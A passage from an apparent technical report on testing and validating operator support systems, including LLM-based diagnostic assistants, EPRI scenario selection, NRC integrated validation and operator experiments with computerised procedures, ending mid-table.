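Dave and colleagues tested the design on part of an Argonne liquid sodium test facility that has no reactor. Facility staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple (an electrical temperature sensor) at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, once the change clearly exceeded the normal noise, five residuals moved away from zero. Only a failure of that thermocouple matched this set of residuals. GPT-4 identified this fault correctly, listed the sensors involved and explained why the other faults didn't fit.

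The test covered one fault. No operators evaluated the explanations, and Dave and colleagues gave no error rate. In a press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the laboratory claimed that the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations". One success cannot support that claim, because the zero-failure formula still gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 95 percent for the failure rate.

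The answers Dave and colleagues printed also contain details a tester should follow up. The diagnosis was F6, and GPT-4 listed the excluded faults as F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, which leaves F5 unaccounted for. Two residuals have the same name although they depend on different sensors. These oddities may come from the data GPT-4 received, and neither affected the diagnosis.

In a third, more important answer, about a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but it didn't follow from the reason given. For this type of question, conventional software calculates statistics from the sensor readings and GPT-4 judges whether they look normal. The language model therefore does some of the diagnosis, and an assessor should test this function more strictly than the one that only restates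 PRO-AID's result.

In a later, undated description of PRO-AID, Argonne National Laboratory adds an image model that converts a plant's piping diagrams into the input file from which PRO-AID builds its equations. If the image model places a thermocouple on the wrong side of a heat exchanger, the equations will be wrong, and the language model may give a clear explanation of a false diagnosis. Engineers can catch this error by comparing the file with the drawings before anyone uses the system.

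The laboratory also mentions studies of PRO-AID with nuclear plant operators on a full-scope simulator and tests on data from two US utilities, but it doesn't say that the language model was part of either. Argonne researchers have since worked on an assistant that also covers maintenance, described in a short paper by Clifford, Kultgen and Heifetz (2025), *Developing a Natural Language Assistant for Operations and Maintenance in Nuclear Systems*.

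Some systems use both approaches. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), the software either runs a diagnostic tool or gives the language model stored knowledge about the plant, depending on the type of question. The assessor also has to check how the software makes this choice. If rewording a question changes how the software handles it, the operator may get the model's inference when a calculation was available.

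### A testbed in which the model interprets live data

Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, gave the language model a larger role. Their testbed at Texas A&M University contains no nuclear fuel and uses three connected fluid loops and electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts to imitate a small reactor.

When a user asks a question, software collects the current readings and adds forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the testbed. The software turns both into text and sends them with the question to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The standing instructions include temperature limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters. GPT-4o has no separate diagnostic program or calculation tool, so it has to compare the readings itself.

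Lim and colleagues printed one complete example. The testbed was idle, with everything at about 26 °C, and the user asked what would happen if it had to supply 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. The digital twin forecast that this would take 5.33 kilowatts of heat and bring the heaters to about 90 °C. GPT-4o quoted the twin's figures correctly but mistook the forecast for how the testbed should already be running. Although nothing was wrong and nobody had yet raised the power, it wrote that the low temperatures indicated "insufficient heat generation" and that the heaters were not operating at the required power.

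Lim and colleagues describe the result more favourably than the printed answer supports. They credit GPT-4o with recognising that the inserted control rod explained the lack of power, and with recommending steps of 5 percent with 30-second pauses. In the printed answer, GPT-4o notes the rod's position but doesn't give it as the cause, and it recommends only a gradual adjustment. The missing advice may come from another run, which would suggest that the answers varied, but the researchers report no repeated trials. They also write that GPT-4o flagged impossible data such as negative flow rates, but they don't say how many cases they tried or how many it missed. No operators took part in the study.

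The digital twin's forecast was also inaccurate, with temperatures mostly 2 to 4 degrees too low. Lim and colleagues call this a slight conservative bias, but a low forecast errs in the unsafe direction when a user wants to know whether equipment will stay below an upper limit. The text sent to GPT-4o gave no margin of error for the forecast, so the answer couldn't include a warning about this error.

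### Agents that work through procedures

Other developers want software to navigate the control room's screens and carry out procedure steps. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without a language model at its core. The researchers recorded where people clicked in a simulated control room and built a map of the screens by hand. The map holds the name and position of each element and the menu that leads to it. Given a written step, the software finds the matching element, follows the path to it and makes the clicks.

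Researchers tested AutoGraph on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled nuclear plant, using 29 steps such as checking whether a pressure was 13.86 megapascals. Six graduate students did the same tasks, with a reward for the fastest. AutoGraph was faster in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant. The comparison measured only speed, and only on panels the researchers had already mapped. They didn't test a rearranged screen, where a click at the old position might select something else. An engineer can at least inspect every stored path in advance, but can't do the same for every answer a language model might give.

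*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that extends AutoGraph. A neural network identifies the event, and AutoGraph maps the relevant procedure onto the screens. A simulated operator estimates how long each step takes and how demanding it is, and a language model estimates how conditions in the control room affect the chance of human error. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. When the risk is high, the system may only make suggestions, and a person has to approve any action.

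The gate addresses the risk of operator error, but it doesn't show that the procedure is right for the plant. If the neural network identifies the wrong event, the gate may rate the steps of the wrong procedure as easy and safe. Its estimate may also come late, since the language model's part of the analysis can take up to 150 seconds.

The trial of NuHF-Claw used shutdown procedures on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600. The participants were graduate students, but the paper lists three in its description of the experiment and six in its results. Sessions of 20 to 40 minutes yielded about three hours of data, which is more consistent with six participants. Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated operator's times and workload closely matched the students' measured times and questionnaire answers.

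They don't name the language model's version or report how often the system gave wrong or invented advice. They present the gate as a protection against hallucinations but don't count the unsafe recommendations it stopped. Their plans include trials with working control room crews.

A developer could save work by having a language model convert written procedures into a map of steps and conditions. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) points out that a model that tends to put steps in the wrong order would then be producing the structure meant to prevent such errors. Engineers should therefore check every step and link against the approved text, as they would check the rules of a procedure tracker like EOPTS.

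*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) argues that in regulated work a formal model of the process, rather than the language model, must determine which actions are available at each point. Conventional code can enforce this restriction and can be tested by conventional methods. But the restriction fails if the language model decides whether a condition has been met and gets it wrong. For example, a language model that reports an open valve as closed could make the next step available too early.

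### A test plan

Testing should start with plant situations, taken from a simulator or from records, for which engineers have already agreed on an acceptable answer. The testers then apply the checks below to each situation.

| Check | What the testers do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable answers | Compare each number, equipment name and procedure step with the material the model received | A claim has no source, or its source doesn't support it |
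| Repeated runs | Ask the same question many times with the same data | The diagnosis, advice or an important warning changes |
| Reworded questions | Use abbreviations, spelling mistakes and questions that suggest an answer | The answer follows the wording instead of the data |
| Missing or contradictory data | Remove a gauge, freeze a reading, or show flow through a "closed" valve | The answer is confident and doesn't mention the problem |
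| Questions to decline | Ask about equipment outside the approved scope, or how to disable a safeguard | The assistant answers, or it refuses a legitimate question |
| Changes | Repeat the full set after any change to the system | A safety-relevant answer that was right is now wrong |

A program can do much of the tracing by searching the source material for every number and equipment name in an answer. This would catch an invented valve, but it would have missed the error in the testbed's answer, which was a wrong interpretation of correct figures, so an engineer also has to read the conclusions.

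For a design like Argonne's, the testers should also deliberately give the language model a false diagnosis and check whether its explanation mentions the readings that contradict the diagnosis. A persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would encourage automation bias, in which operators follow bad advice because they rely on the system too much.

Rare errors take many repetitions to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2 percent of the time, ten runs have only an 18 percent chance of revealing it:

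1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 150 runs. That many runs is practical for the few questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, particularly if a program compares the answers and passes only the unusual ones to an engineer.

Repeating the same test situations is no substitute for testing more of them. Forty situations, each with five wordings and ten runs per wording, produce 2,000 answers. Even if all the answers are acceptable, the zero-failure bound for new situations is calculated from the 40 situations, which gives an upper limit of about 7 percent. This limit holds only if the 40 are representative of the situations that will arise at the plant.

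The tank can be used to check how the assistant handles missing data. If both level gauges are working and agree, a leak is a reasonable conclusion. If the testers remove one gauge, the assistant should say that a fault in the other could also explain the readings. If they leave both gauges in place but make them disagree, it should report the disagreement rather than silently pick one. The testers should also supply readings that are ten minutes old, because an accurate summary of old data can be dangerous during a fast-moving accident.

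Tests of refusals should measure both how often the assistant answers questions it should decline and how often it declines questions it should answer. If an assistant declines 49 of 50 questions that it should decline, but also 15 of 50 ordinary questions about procedures, operators may stop using it or learn to rephrase their questions until it answers. Conventional software can enforce some limits without relying on the model's judgement. For example, if the assistant may only point to approved procedures, the software can block any answer that cites a document outside the approved set.

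To retest an assistant, the plant needs a record of the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the search index and the documents behind each result. Testers should compare old and new answers question by question, because the total score can rise even when an update introduces serious errors. An update might raise the score from 380 to 384 out of 400 by correcting 16 answers but getting 12 wrong that were previously right, and one of those 12 may concern a stuck relief valve.

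The Gemma results may include a case of this. Without the search program, the extra training raised the overall score from 51.94 to 75.61 percent, but the score on the 136 questions with diagrams fell from 71.32 to 65.44 percent. The drop amounts to only eight questions and could be due to chance, but a plant whose operators ask about piping diagrams would still want to investigate it before installing the new version.

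Developers may adjust a system until it passes the test questions they know, so the assessor should withhold some test situations for each retest. As with a retrained fault classifier, an earlier version's passes don't count for a new version. The plant's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running until the retest is complete.

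## Choosing validation scenarios and judging the whole system

The parts of an operator support system can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. Suppose a fault classifier needs three flags in a row, one every 10 seconds, before it reports a fault. The procedure tracker reads its inputs every 8 seconds, and a language model takes 20 seconds to write an explanation. Each delay may be acceptable by itself, but together they could make the crew wait 58 seconds for advice, which may be too long in a fast accident.

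A validation scenario is a realistic test of the complete system in a situation that is known to be demanding but within the system's intended range. The system runs while the plant readings change, as they would in service. EPRI's 1995 guidelines put these scenarios last, after the checks of the rules and the code. Those earlier checks also cover inputs outside the intended range, so the scenarios can concentrate on events the system is meant to handle.

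### Six types of scenario

The guidelines, NUREG/CR-6316, sort scenarios mainly by where the expected result comes from.

| Type | Source of the expected result | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measurements from an operating plant | Real behaviour at full size | Mostly normal operation, with gaps and drifting instruments |
| Test | Measurements from an experimental facility | Many calibrated instruments | The facility is usually smaller than a plant |
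| Basics | A textbook calculation | The right answer is known | Usually too simple for the whole system |
| Code | Another program that experts already accept | Covers cases nobody has measured | The other program may be wrong |
| Licensing | Accidents that regulations or guidelines say to analyse | Covers the regulator's concerns | Deliberately pessimistic, so no real event matches it |
| Regression | Trusted cases from an earlier version | Shows whether a change broke something | Less useful for new software |

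The first five rows follow EPRI's order of preference for new software, which depends on how closely each type of scenario represents the real plant. Plant records come first, provided that engineers know the starting conditions, the state of the equipment, what the operators did and how accurate the instruments were. An experimental facility is one step further from the real plant because of its size. The leaking tank's mass balance is a basics scenario, and it works well for cold water in a sealed system. In a vessel full of high-pressure steam, the steam can hold back the incoming water, and the simple calculation no longer gives the right level.

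Licensing scenarios come last in the order, but EPRI wanted testers to include every applicable one, however many plant records were available. For modified software, regression scenarios come first and the rest of the order stays the same.

A plant record shows what happened but not what an operator support system should have advised, so validating the advice requires another source. For software that applies operating procedures, EPRI preferred to compare the software's output with the written procedure. To make this comparison, an engineer uses the approved text to work out which steps applied at each moment of the recorded event.

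### The survey of 39 validations

EPRI's contractor contacted 11 organisations to find out how the industry chose its scenarios, and reviewed 29 documents, which gave details of 39 software validations. The contractor found no standard, regulation or guideline for the number or type of scenarios. Companies' quality procedures sometimes specified who should run the scenarios, but not which ones or how many.

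Most validations used between 10 and 70 scenarios. The smallest number was 2 and the largest about 3,860, for a general stress-analysis program that its developers could check against thousands of textbook problems. Licensing scenarios, the type EPRI ranked last, were used most. They made up 33 percent of the uses, compared with 27 percent for plant scenarios and 20 percent for test scenarios. The industry may have relied on them because good plant records are hard to get.

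The survey shows what was customary, but not how many scenarios are enough. EPRI did not rate how well the scenarios found faults, and it presumed they were acceptable wherever the NRC had accepted the software. Also, most of the 39 programs calculated reactor behaviour for engineers, and only a few, such as displays of safety readings, resembled operator support systems.

### Choosing scenarios for System A

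EPRI tried its selection procedure on "System A", an early, generic version of EOPTS, the procedure tracker for boiling water reactors. The engineer first decides which types of scenario apply and whether the software is new or modified. The software's class and range of use then determine the number of scenarios. System A needed at least 12 to 20.

Next, the engineer selects scenarios in order of preference, starting with plant scenarios and moving to the next type only when these run out, don't cover the intended range or don't suit the system. If published events and guidelines provide too few, the engineer writes new scenarios. Each needs a demanding situation that other experts would recognise, an event that starts it, the plant states that should follow and the state in which it should end.

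Few well-documented plant events suited System A. The NRC received about 1,900 event reports in 1991 but sent special investigation teams to only 16 events, and those teams' reports were a main source of usable detail. EPRI chose six plant scenarios:

- transient and stability tests at Peach Bottom 2
- excessively fast cooling at LaSalle 1
- feedwater oscillations that led to a reactor trip at Dresden 3
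- loss of off-site power at Vermont Yankee
- an interaction between the depressurisation and core cooling systems at River Bend 1
- a partial failure to insert the control rods at Browns Ferry 3

It found no suitable test, basics or code scenarios, so the other ten were licensing scenarios:

- a faulty pressure regulator that increases steam flow
- loss of normal feedwater
- loss of all alternating-current power, on and off the site
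- a controller fault that reduces the flow of water through the core
- a dropped control rod
- unintended closure of the main steam isolation valves
- a main steam line break
- a main feedwater line break
- closure of the steam isolation valves, after which the reactor fails to trip
- loss of feedwater, after which the reactor fails to trip

The total of 16 scenarios is within the recommended range. Ten are licensing cases, although EPRI had wanted to emphasize plant data. EPRI also meant to sample each of eight groups of initiating events. One group is an increase in the amount of water in the reactor, but none of the ten licensing scenarios clearly begins that way. An assessor can find such gaps by listing the groups beside the scenarios. EPRI concluded that the final choice of scenarios needed an experienced nuclear engineer. It reported no results from running them.

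To run the Vermont Yankee scenario, testers could feed the recorded readings to System A and compare its recommended procedures with those the approved text requires. EPRI's rule was to accept a result that agrees "reasonably" closely with the source, conditionally accept one whose differences engineers can explain, and reject any other. That rule leaves much to judgement, so the testers should decide beforehand which differences matter, such as a correct procedure that appears two minutes late.

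### Integrated system validation

Correct advice doesn't help if the crew misreads it or finds it too late. Integrated system validation tests whether real crews, using the complete control room, can keep the plant safe. The NRC describes it in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review human factors work at nuclear plants. The review applies to changes that alter operators' tasks or might worsen their performance. A system that shows a crew which emergency procedure to open would very probably qualify.

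The NRC wants the tests to resemble real operation closely. The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including the background noise, the delays before readings reach the screens, and the displays that aren't needed for the scenario. The participants should be licensed operators of varied age and experience, in crews of the minimum, normal and maximum size. The plant may not pick its best crews, and nobody who helped design the system may take part. The crews train until their performance is stable, but they don't practise the test scenarios.

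The people who run the validation must also be independent of the designers. In EPRI's survey, however, the developers of new software usually chose the scenarios themselves. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, pointed out that full independence is hard to achieve because writing difficult scenarios requires experts who know the new system well. As a reasonable compromise, the designers can explain how the system could fail, and the independent team can choose the scenarios and score the results.

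Scenarios have to cover a range of plant conditions, tasks and sources of difficulty, such as a sudden rise in workload after a quiet period. Interim guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* lets reviewers concentrate on the aspects that most affect risk when a full review would take too much effort.

NUREG-0711 gives the example of a broken steam generator tube when the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed. The remaining signs are small changes in pressure and level that could have other causes, so the crew has to reason beyond its procedures. The five-rule adviser described earlier would give no advice in this case.

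### Pass criteria

Testers check whether the plant stayed safe, but they also measure the crew's task performance, workload and situation awareness, meaning how well operators know the plant's present state and can foresee its next one. They need these measures because, as O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) warned in *Integrated System Validation*, skilled operators can often make up for a poor design, but with high workload and stress. A crew may be able to do this for a 40-minute test but not for a whole night.

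The NRC asks the plant to state, for each measure, the criterion, the basis for it and whether missing it fails the design or only helps to explain a problem. A criterion may come from engineering analysis, from one or more existing systems or from expert judgement. For the broken tube, the criteria might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Criterion | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
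| Level in the leaking steam generator | Water never enters the steam line | Engineering analysis | Pass or fail |
| Isolating the steam generator | The right one, within 30 minutes | Engineering analysis | Pass or fail |
| Situation awareness | The crew names a tube leak as a possible cause before it isolates anything | Expert judgement | Pass or fail |
| Workload | Questionnaire score no higher than in the present control room | Existing system | Diagnostic |
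| Searching for displays | Less than a tenth of the crew's time | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |

The criteria must be set before the first run. Otherwise, if a crew takes 34 minutes to isolate the steam generator, evaluators may be tempted to decide that 35 would have been safe. The NRC reviews the detailed scenarios and criteria, and doesn't accept a submission that only promises to develop them later. If the design fails a pass-or-fail measure, the plant must resolve the problem before the design is accepted, and should normally repeat the kind of test in which the problem appeared.

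Criteria for plant performance are easier to justify than criteria for operator performance. An engineer can calculate when a steam generator will overfill, but Boring and Lau noted that the minimum standard for operators' performance is often unclear. They wanted testers to drop measures that don't help decide whether the system is acceptable, even scientifically interesting ones.

### What eight successful crews show

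Licensed operators are always in demand for other work, so a plant may be able to spare only eight crews. Assume that all eight pass a scenario. The zero-failure formula used for fault classifiers also works for crews, and it gives a 95 percent lower limit on the share of all crews that would pass:

0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

The result is therefore consistent with a system that nearly a third of crews would fail to use safely. With seven passes and one failure, the lower limit drops to 53 percent. Raising the limit to 90 percent would require 29 crews to pass without a failure, and raising it to 95 percent would require 59. Even if one crew in five would fail, there would be a 17 percent chance that all eight would pass.

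Giving each crew more scenarios shows how well the system works in more situations, but it doesn't add crews. If eight crews each pass 16 scenarios, there are 128 successful runs, but the lower limit on the success rate for any one scenario is still 69 percent. Variation between crews also affects comparisons, and Boring and Lau wrote that simulator studies typically need more than ten results for each condition to detect a medium-sized difference.

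Testers can get more from the same crews by recording how much margin each one had. Say the eight crews isolated the steam generator after 18 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, statistical tables for eight results give a factor of 3.19, and the testers can calculate a limit that should cover 95 percent of crews, with 95 percent confidence:

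18 + 3.19 × 3 ≈ 27.6 minutes

This limit is within the 30 minutes allowed, and it is much stronger evidence than the eight passes alone. With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the limit would be 30.8 minutes and the evidence would be insufficient, even if every crew had finished in time. The calculation assumes that completion times follow a bell curve, which they may not. A crew that follows a wrong diagnosis could take an hour, and eight ordinary results provide little evidence of how often that happens.

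Crews also behave differently in a simulator than in a real plant. O'Hara and colleagues noted that simulator crews expect something to go wrong and face no conflict between safety and keeping the plant running. The NRC asks for a margin of error, because performance varies more in real operation, and for a written account of the tests' limitations.

### Events that no scenario covers

A list of known scenarios can miss the accident that eventually happens. The Three Mile Island accident began with a loss of feedwater, a standard scenario, but a stuck valve and a misleading lamp led to a situation that no standard scenario described. A crew could have passed a test on the loss of feedwater alone and still been misled by the lamp.

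Testers can combine failures, but they can't try every combination. If each of the 16 scenarios for System A could occur with any one of 20 equipment failures, there would be 320 combinations. With any two of the 20 failures, there would be 3,040. Boring and Lau knew of no formal method for calculating what share of all possible scenarios a given set covers, so the choice depends on experts. The most useful failures to add are probably those that remove evidence a crew relies on, like that of the radiation monitors. The NRC warns against choosing too many "textbook" accidents that fit the procedures well.

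Some tests should also include failures of the support system itself. EPRI's scenarios did not cover recovery from software faults, which it left to earlier tests. The NRC's list includes the loss of alarms, displays and computerised procedures, as well as a failure that affects several instrument systems during an accident. An assessor should add wrong advice from a system that seems to be working, because the crew is less likely to notice it than a blank screen.

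A crew can't repeat the same accident with right, missing and wrong advice, because it would remember the cause. Testers can rotate the conditions among three groups of crews instead:

| Crews | Tube leak | Steam line break | Loss of feedwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Right advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
| Group B | No advice | Wrong advice | Right advice |
| Group C | Wrong advice | Right advice | No advice |

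Every group meets every accident and every condition once, so a group of unusually skilled crews doesn't favour one condition. The crews need further runs with correct advice, or they will learn that a third of the advice is wrong. The briefing can also make crews behave in ways that real operators wouldn't. O'Hara and colleagues gave the example of telling a crew to be careful because the procedures may mislead it.

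This design divides an already small sample. With nine crews, only three receive wrong advice during the tube leak, and if all three cope, the lower limit on the pass rate is 37 percent. Such a test is good for revealing a serious problem, since one crew isolating the wrong steam generator is reason enough to investigate, but it can't show that the problem is rare. None of these additions can guarantee that a crew will handle an event nobody anticipated.

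### Testing early in design

Integrated system validation happens late, when the plant has paid for the design and correcting it is expensive. Boring and Lau argued for testing from the first prototypes onward, with simple methods if time is short. For example, a few operators looking at drawings of the screens could discover that the "no known fault fits" message is too easy to overlook, long before anyone programs it.

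According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), many experts at a 2015 workshop saw validation in several stages as one of the most promising ways to gain confidence in the results. They also considered the series of results useful evidence because it shows how the design and the operators' performance improved. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* similarly suggests that repeated early tests can support a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

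Passing an early test is weaker evidence if the product changes afterwards. Early tests also use up scarce crews, because the NRC excludes people who took part in earlier evaluations from the final tests. It also wants a pilot test with other participants. If a plant with eight crews uses two for early tests and one for the pilot, five remain for the final tests. If all five pass, the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the pass rate is 55 percent, compared with 69 percent if all eight crews took the final tests and passed.

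The early tests are usually worth this drawback, since finding a fault matters more than getting a slightly better statistic for a faulty design. People from outside the plant can also help. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the NRC and the University of Central Florida used students as substitutes for operators, with simplified tasks and screens. Tests with students could show whether a display is readable, but not whether a licensed crew can resist a wrong diagnosis.

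### A chemical plant without a full-scope simulator

EPRI and the NRC wrote for nuclear plants, but several of their methods can be adapted to a chemical plant without a full-scope simulator. The plant's hazard study can replace the licensing scenarios, because it lists the deviations that could lead to a fire or a release.

Recordings of past upsets are the best starting point. Engineers feed the readings to the support system at their original speed and compare its advice with an answer they agreed on beforehand. Minor upsets may be recorded often enough to give a useful statistic, but it would apply only to upsets of that kind. The recorded readings don't change in response to an operator's actions, so they can't show whether following the advice would have helped.

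The plant can run these tests on a simulation of one section instead of the whole site. A model of the leaking tank needs little more than the tank's mass balance, a pump and a few valves. Operators can close a valve on the screen and watch the level respond, and testers can freeze a gauge's reading or make the system identify the wrong gauge as faulty. Such a model leaves out the other alarms and telephone calls that distract operators, so good results may not hold during a large upset.

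Talking through an event at a table requires even less equipment. The NRC accepts this as a way to verify a procedure when nobody can walk through it in the plant or on a simulator, although it still expects procedures to be validated in a simulation. For an event like the one at Milford Haven, testers could show one pair of operators the alarms at the recorded pace without the support system, then show a different pair the same alarms with it. They could see whether each pair noticed that the outlet valve was shut although its display showed it open.

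EPRI also proposed a method for checking rule-based systems. A separate program would follow a path through the rules and describe each plant state and recommended action in words, and a specialist would mark anything that looked wrong. EPRI thought the method could cover dozens or hundreds of conditions in the time one dynamic test takes, but hadn't fully designed or tried it. The method would find faulty rules but couldn't show how operators react to them.

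Before operators see any advice, the plant can also run the system on live data for several months with its output hidden and count the false alarms. If the plant still has no evidence of how operators use the advice during a serious upset, it should restrict how the system is used, for example by showing the advice only beside the existing alarms and never letting the system recommend switching off a safeguard.

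## What experiments with operators have found

An acceptance test shows whether crews can run a plant safely with a new support system. An experiment compares operators who have the system with operators who don't, so it can also show whether the system improves their work.

### EOPTS and COPMA-II

In the 1980s, control room crews on plant simulators tried EOPTS, the procedure tracker whose rules EPRI verified. Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues (1988) describe in *Testing an expert system* how they measured the crews' responses to accident sequences with and without the tracker. The runs without it are essential because a crew may also handle an accident well through its own skill or because the accident is easy.

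The main early source of figures from licensed operators is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1995 *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, by S. A. Converse of North Carolina State University. COPMA-II, developed at the Halden project, shows a procedure's finished, current and coming steps in different colours, with a flowchart beside them. It can also monitor chosen readings and send commands, but the operators in the study learned only its basic set-up.

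Sixteen licensed operators from one commercial plant worked in teams of two at a one-ninth scale model of a pressurised water reactor, which used electric heaters instead of fuel and freon instead of water. After four hours of training, each team raised and lowered the reactor's power with both paper procedures and COPMA-II. Each team then dealt with two accidents, a small coolant leak and a broken steam generator tube, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

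In the accidents, the teams made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as with paper, but they took longer to make their first response, averaging 297 seconds compared with 209. The time they needed to complete the response did not differ overall. In the routine power changes, neither the times nor the number of errors differed significantly.

The method of counting errors may have favoured COPMA-II. Converse counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of steps as an error. Several operators said that COPMA-II, unlike paper, didn't let them skip ahead to see what was coming. Looking ahead could therefore count against a team using paper, although Converse thought it might be part of skilled operation. The difference in errors was statistically significant only for the coolant leak, and only three of the eight teams made significantly fewer errors with COPMA-II. Even for those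 three, COPMA-II may not explain the difference, because each team used it for one accident and paper for the other.

Some of the delay came from the software's design. Operators complained of slow responses, a pane too small to show enough of the procedure, and boxes so small that they had to click several times, all of which better software could fix. But operators in a 1990 Halden evaluation of the first COPMA were also slower than with paper, and the crews in both studies were unfamiliar with the tool. Converse judged errors more important than speed in recovering from an accident. That is reasonable when a crew has half an hour, but less so when an extra minute and a half uses up most of the time available.

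The operators also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the accidents, none of the six ratings differed between paper and COPMA-II. In the later power changes, operators rated their performance at 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper, although they made no fewer errors. A support system can evidently make experienced operators more confident without making them more accurate, so assessors shouldn't treat operators' approval as evidence of safety.

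Converse recommended at least 20 to 30 operators for such studies. The teams performed about equally well at the end of training but differed significantly once they faced accidents, so a test of basic skill was not enough to make the teams comparable.

### EGIS, a faster start to an emergency

The Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) helps operators in the first minutes after a reactor trip at the APR1400, a Korean pressurised water reactor. The printed procedure takes operators through a long series of checks before they diagnose the accident. EGIS makes the checks itself and displays only the steps that require action, with a diagram of how each failure affects the plant's safety functions. A neural network then suggests a diagnosis.

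In *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, Kang and Lee (2024) tested EGIS with 17 nuclear engineering students on a compact simulator. Eight used EGIS and nine used paper procedures.

| Measure | EGIS | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the initial response | 2 min 47 s | 15 min 21 s |
| Steps left out | 1 | 5 |
| Error rate | 0.56% | 2.48% |
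| Wrong diagnoses | 0 of 8 participants | 2 of 9 participants |
| Workload on the Modified Cooper-Harper scale | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The error rate with EGIS was less than a quarter of the rate with paper, but the two rates are based on only six omissions in total, and Kang and Lee gave no significance test. The percentages imply about 180 steps with EGIS and 200 with paper. If EGIS made no difference and the six omissions fell on these steps at random, the EGIS group would have one or none of them about 14 percent of the time. Both wrong diagnoses would fall in the paper group by chance about 26 percent of the time. The result is encouraging but too weak to support a claim that EGIS prevents errors.

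The difference in time is far too large to dismiss in this way, although much of it came from the design of the comparison, because the software made checks that the EGIS group would otherwise have had to make. That is a benefit if the checks are right, but it gave the students less reason to look at the plant's condition themselves. Newer APR1400 control rooms already have computerised procedures, which Kang and Lee describe as a significant improvement over paper ones. Comparing EGIS with those computerised procedures would show more clearly what it adds.

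To measure situation awareness, Kang and Lee used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which participants rate their own understanding of the situation (U), the demands it made on their attention (D) and the attention they had available (S). The overall score is:

awareness = U − (D − S)

With ratings of 5 for understanding, 4 for demand and 5 for available attention, the score is 6. If a support system reduces the demand to 2, the score rises to 8, even though the operator understands the plant no better. In the Korean trial, EGIS did better on two of the detailed ratings, variability of the situation and division of attention, which concern demand and attention rather than understanding. A self-rating also can't show what a person has missed, since someone who overlooked a failed gauge has no reason to lower the score.

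The students thought EGIS could speed up their work and reduce their workload, but worried that operators might lose track of the plant's state. Kang and Lee consider losing track acceptable during the initial response if the diagnosis is reliable, but see it as a crucial problem later, when the crew has to choose between recovery actions. They plan to help operators follow where they are in the procedure.

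### The Idaho comparison of computerised procedures

In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) compared the three IEEE types at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. Type 1 has only text, Type 2 adds plant data and evaluated steps, and Type 3 also adds built-in controls. Of the 27 participants, 25 were from the laboratory's intern programme, and 19 reported no previous experience with nuclear operations.

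Participants watched a training video and had three minutes to practise each task on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that novices can learn quickly. Each person then started up the reactor three times and dealt with a loss of feedwater three times.

| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Revenue earned during start-up | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
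| Actions taken after the loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 10 | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| SART situation awareness | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

Workload was significantly higher with Type 1 than with Type 2 or Type 3. Earnings during start-up were significantly higher with Type 2 than with Type 1, and participants using Type 2 tripped the reactor least often. Situation awareness didn't differ significantly overall, but during start-up it was higher with Type 2 than with Type 3. Participants took about the same time to complete the tasks with all three.

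Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the best compromise, because it gives operators plant data but has them use controls elsewhere. They think the convenience of Type 3 may reduce operators' awareness of the plant. This is plausible, since an operator who presses a button beside the instruction has less need to look at the main display.

The finding is less certain than it appears because Hall and colleagues analysed 30, 24 and 27 start-ups as separate results, although they came from only 10, 8 and 9 people. Someone who misunderstood the procedure on the first trial may well have misunderstood it again on the next two, so the trials are not independent. Even if they were, most of the differences would have had a 2 to 4 percent probability of arising by chance, so a stricter analysis might find that some are not significant. Hall and colleagues call their findings preliminary because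 of the small sample, the inexperienced participants and the simplified simulator.

### The formaldehyde plant experiment

The largest of these experiments, described in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), used a simulated chemical plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, came from universities in Turin and Dublin. Each had about an hour of training and then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The plant had 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant.

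The researchers added one kind of support at a time across four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
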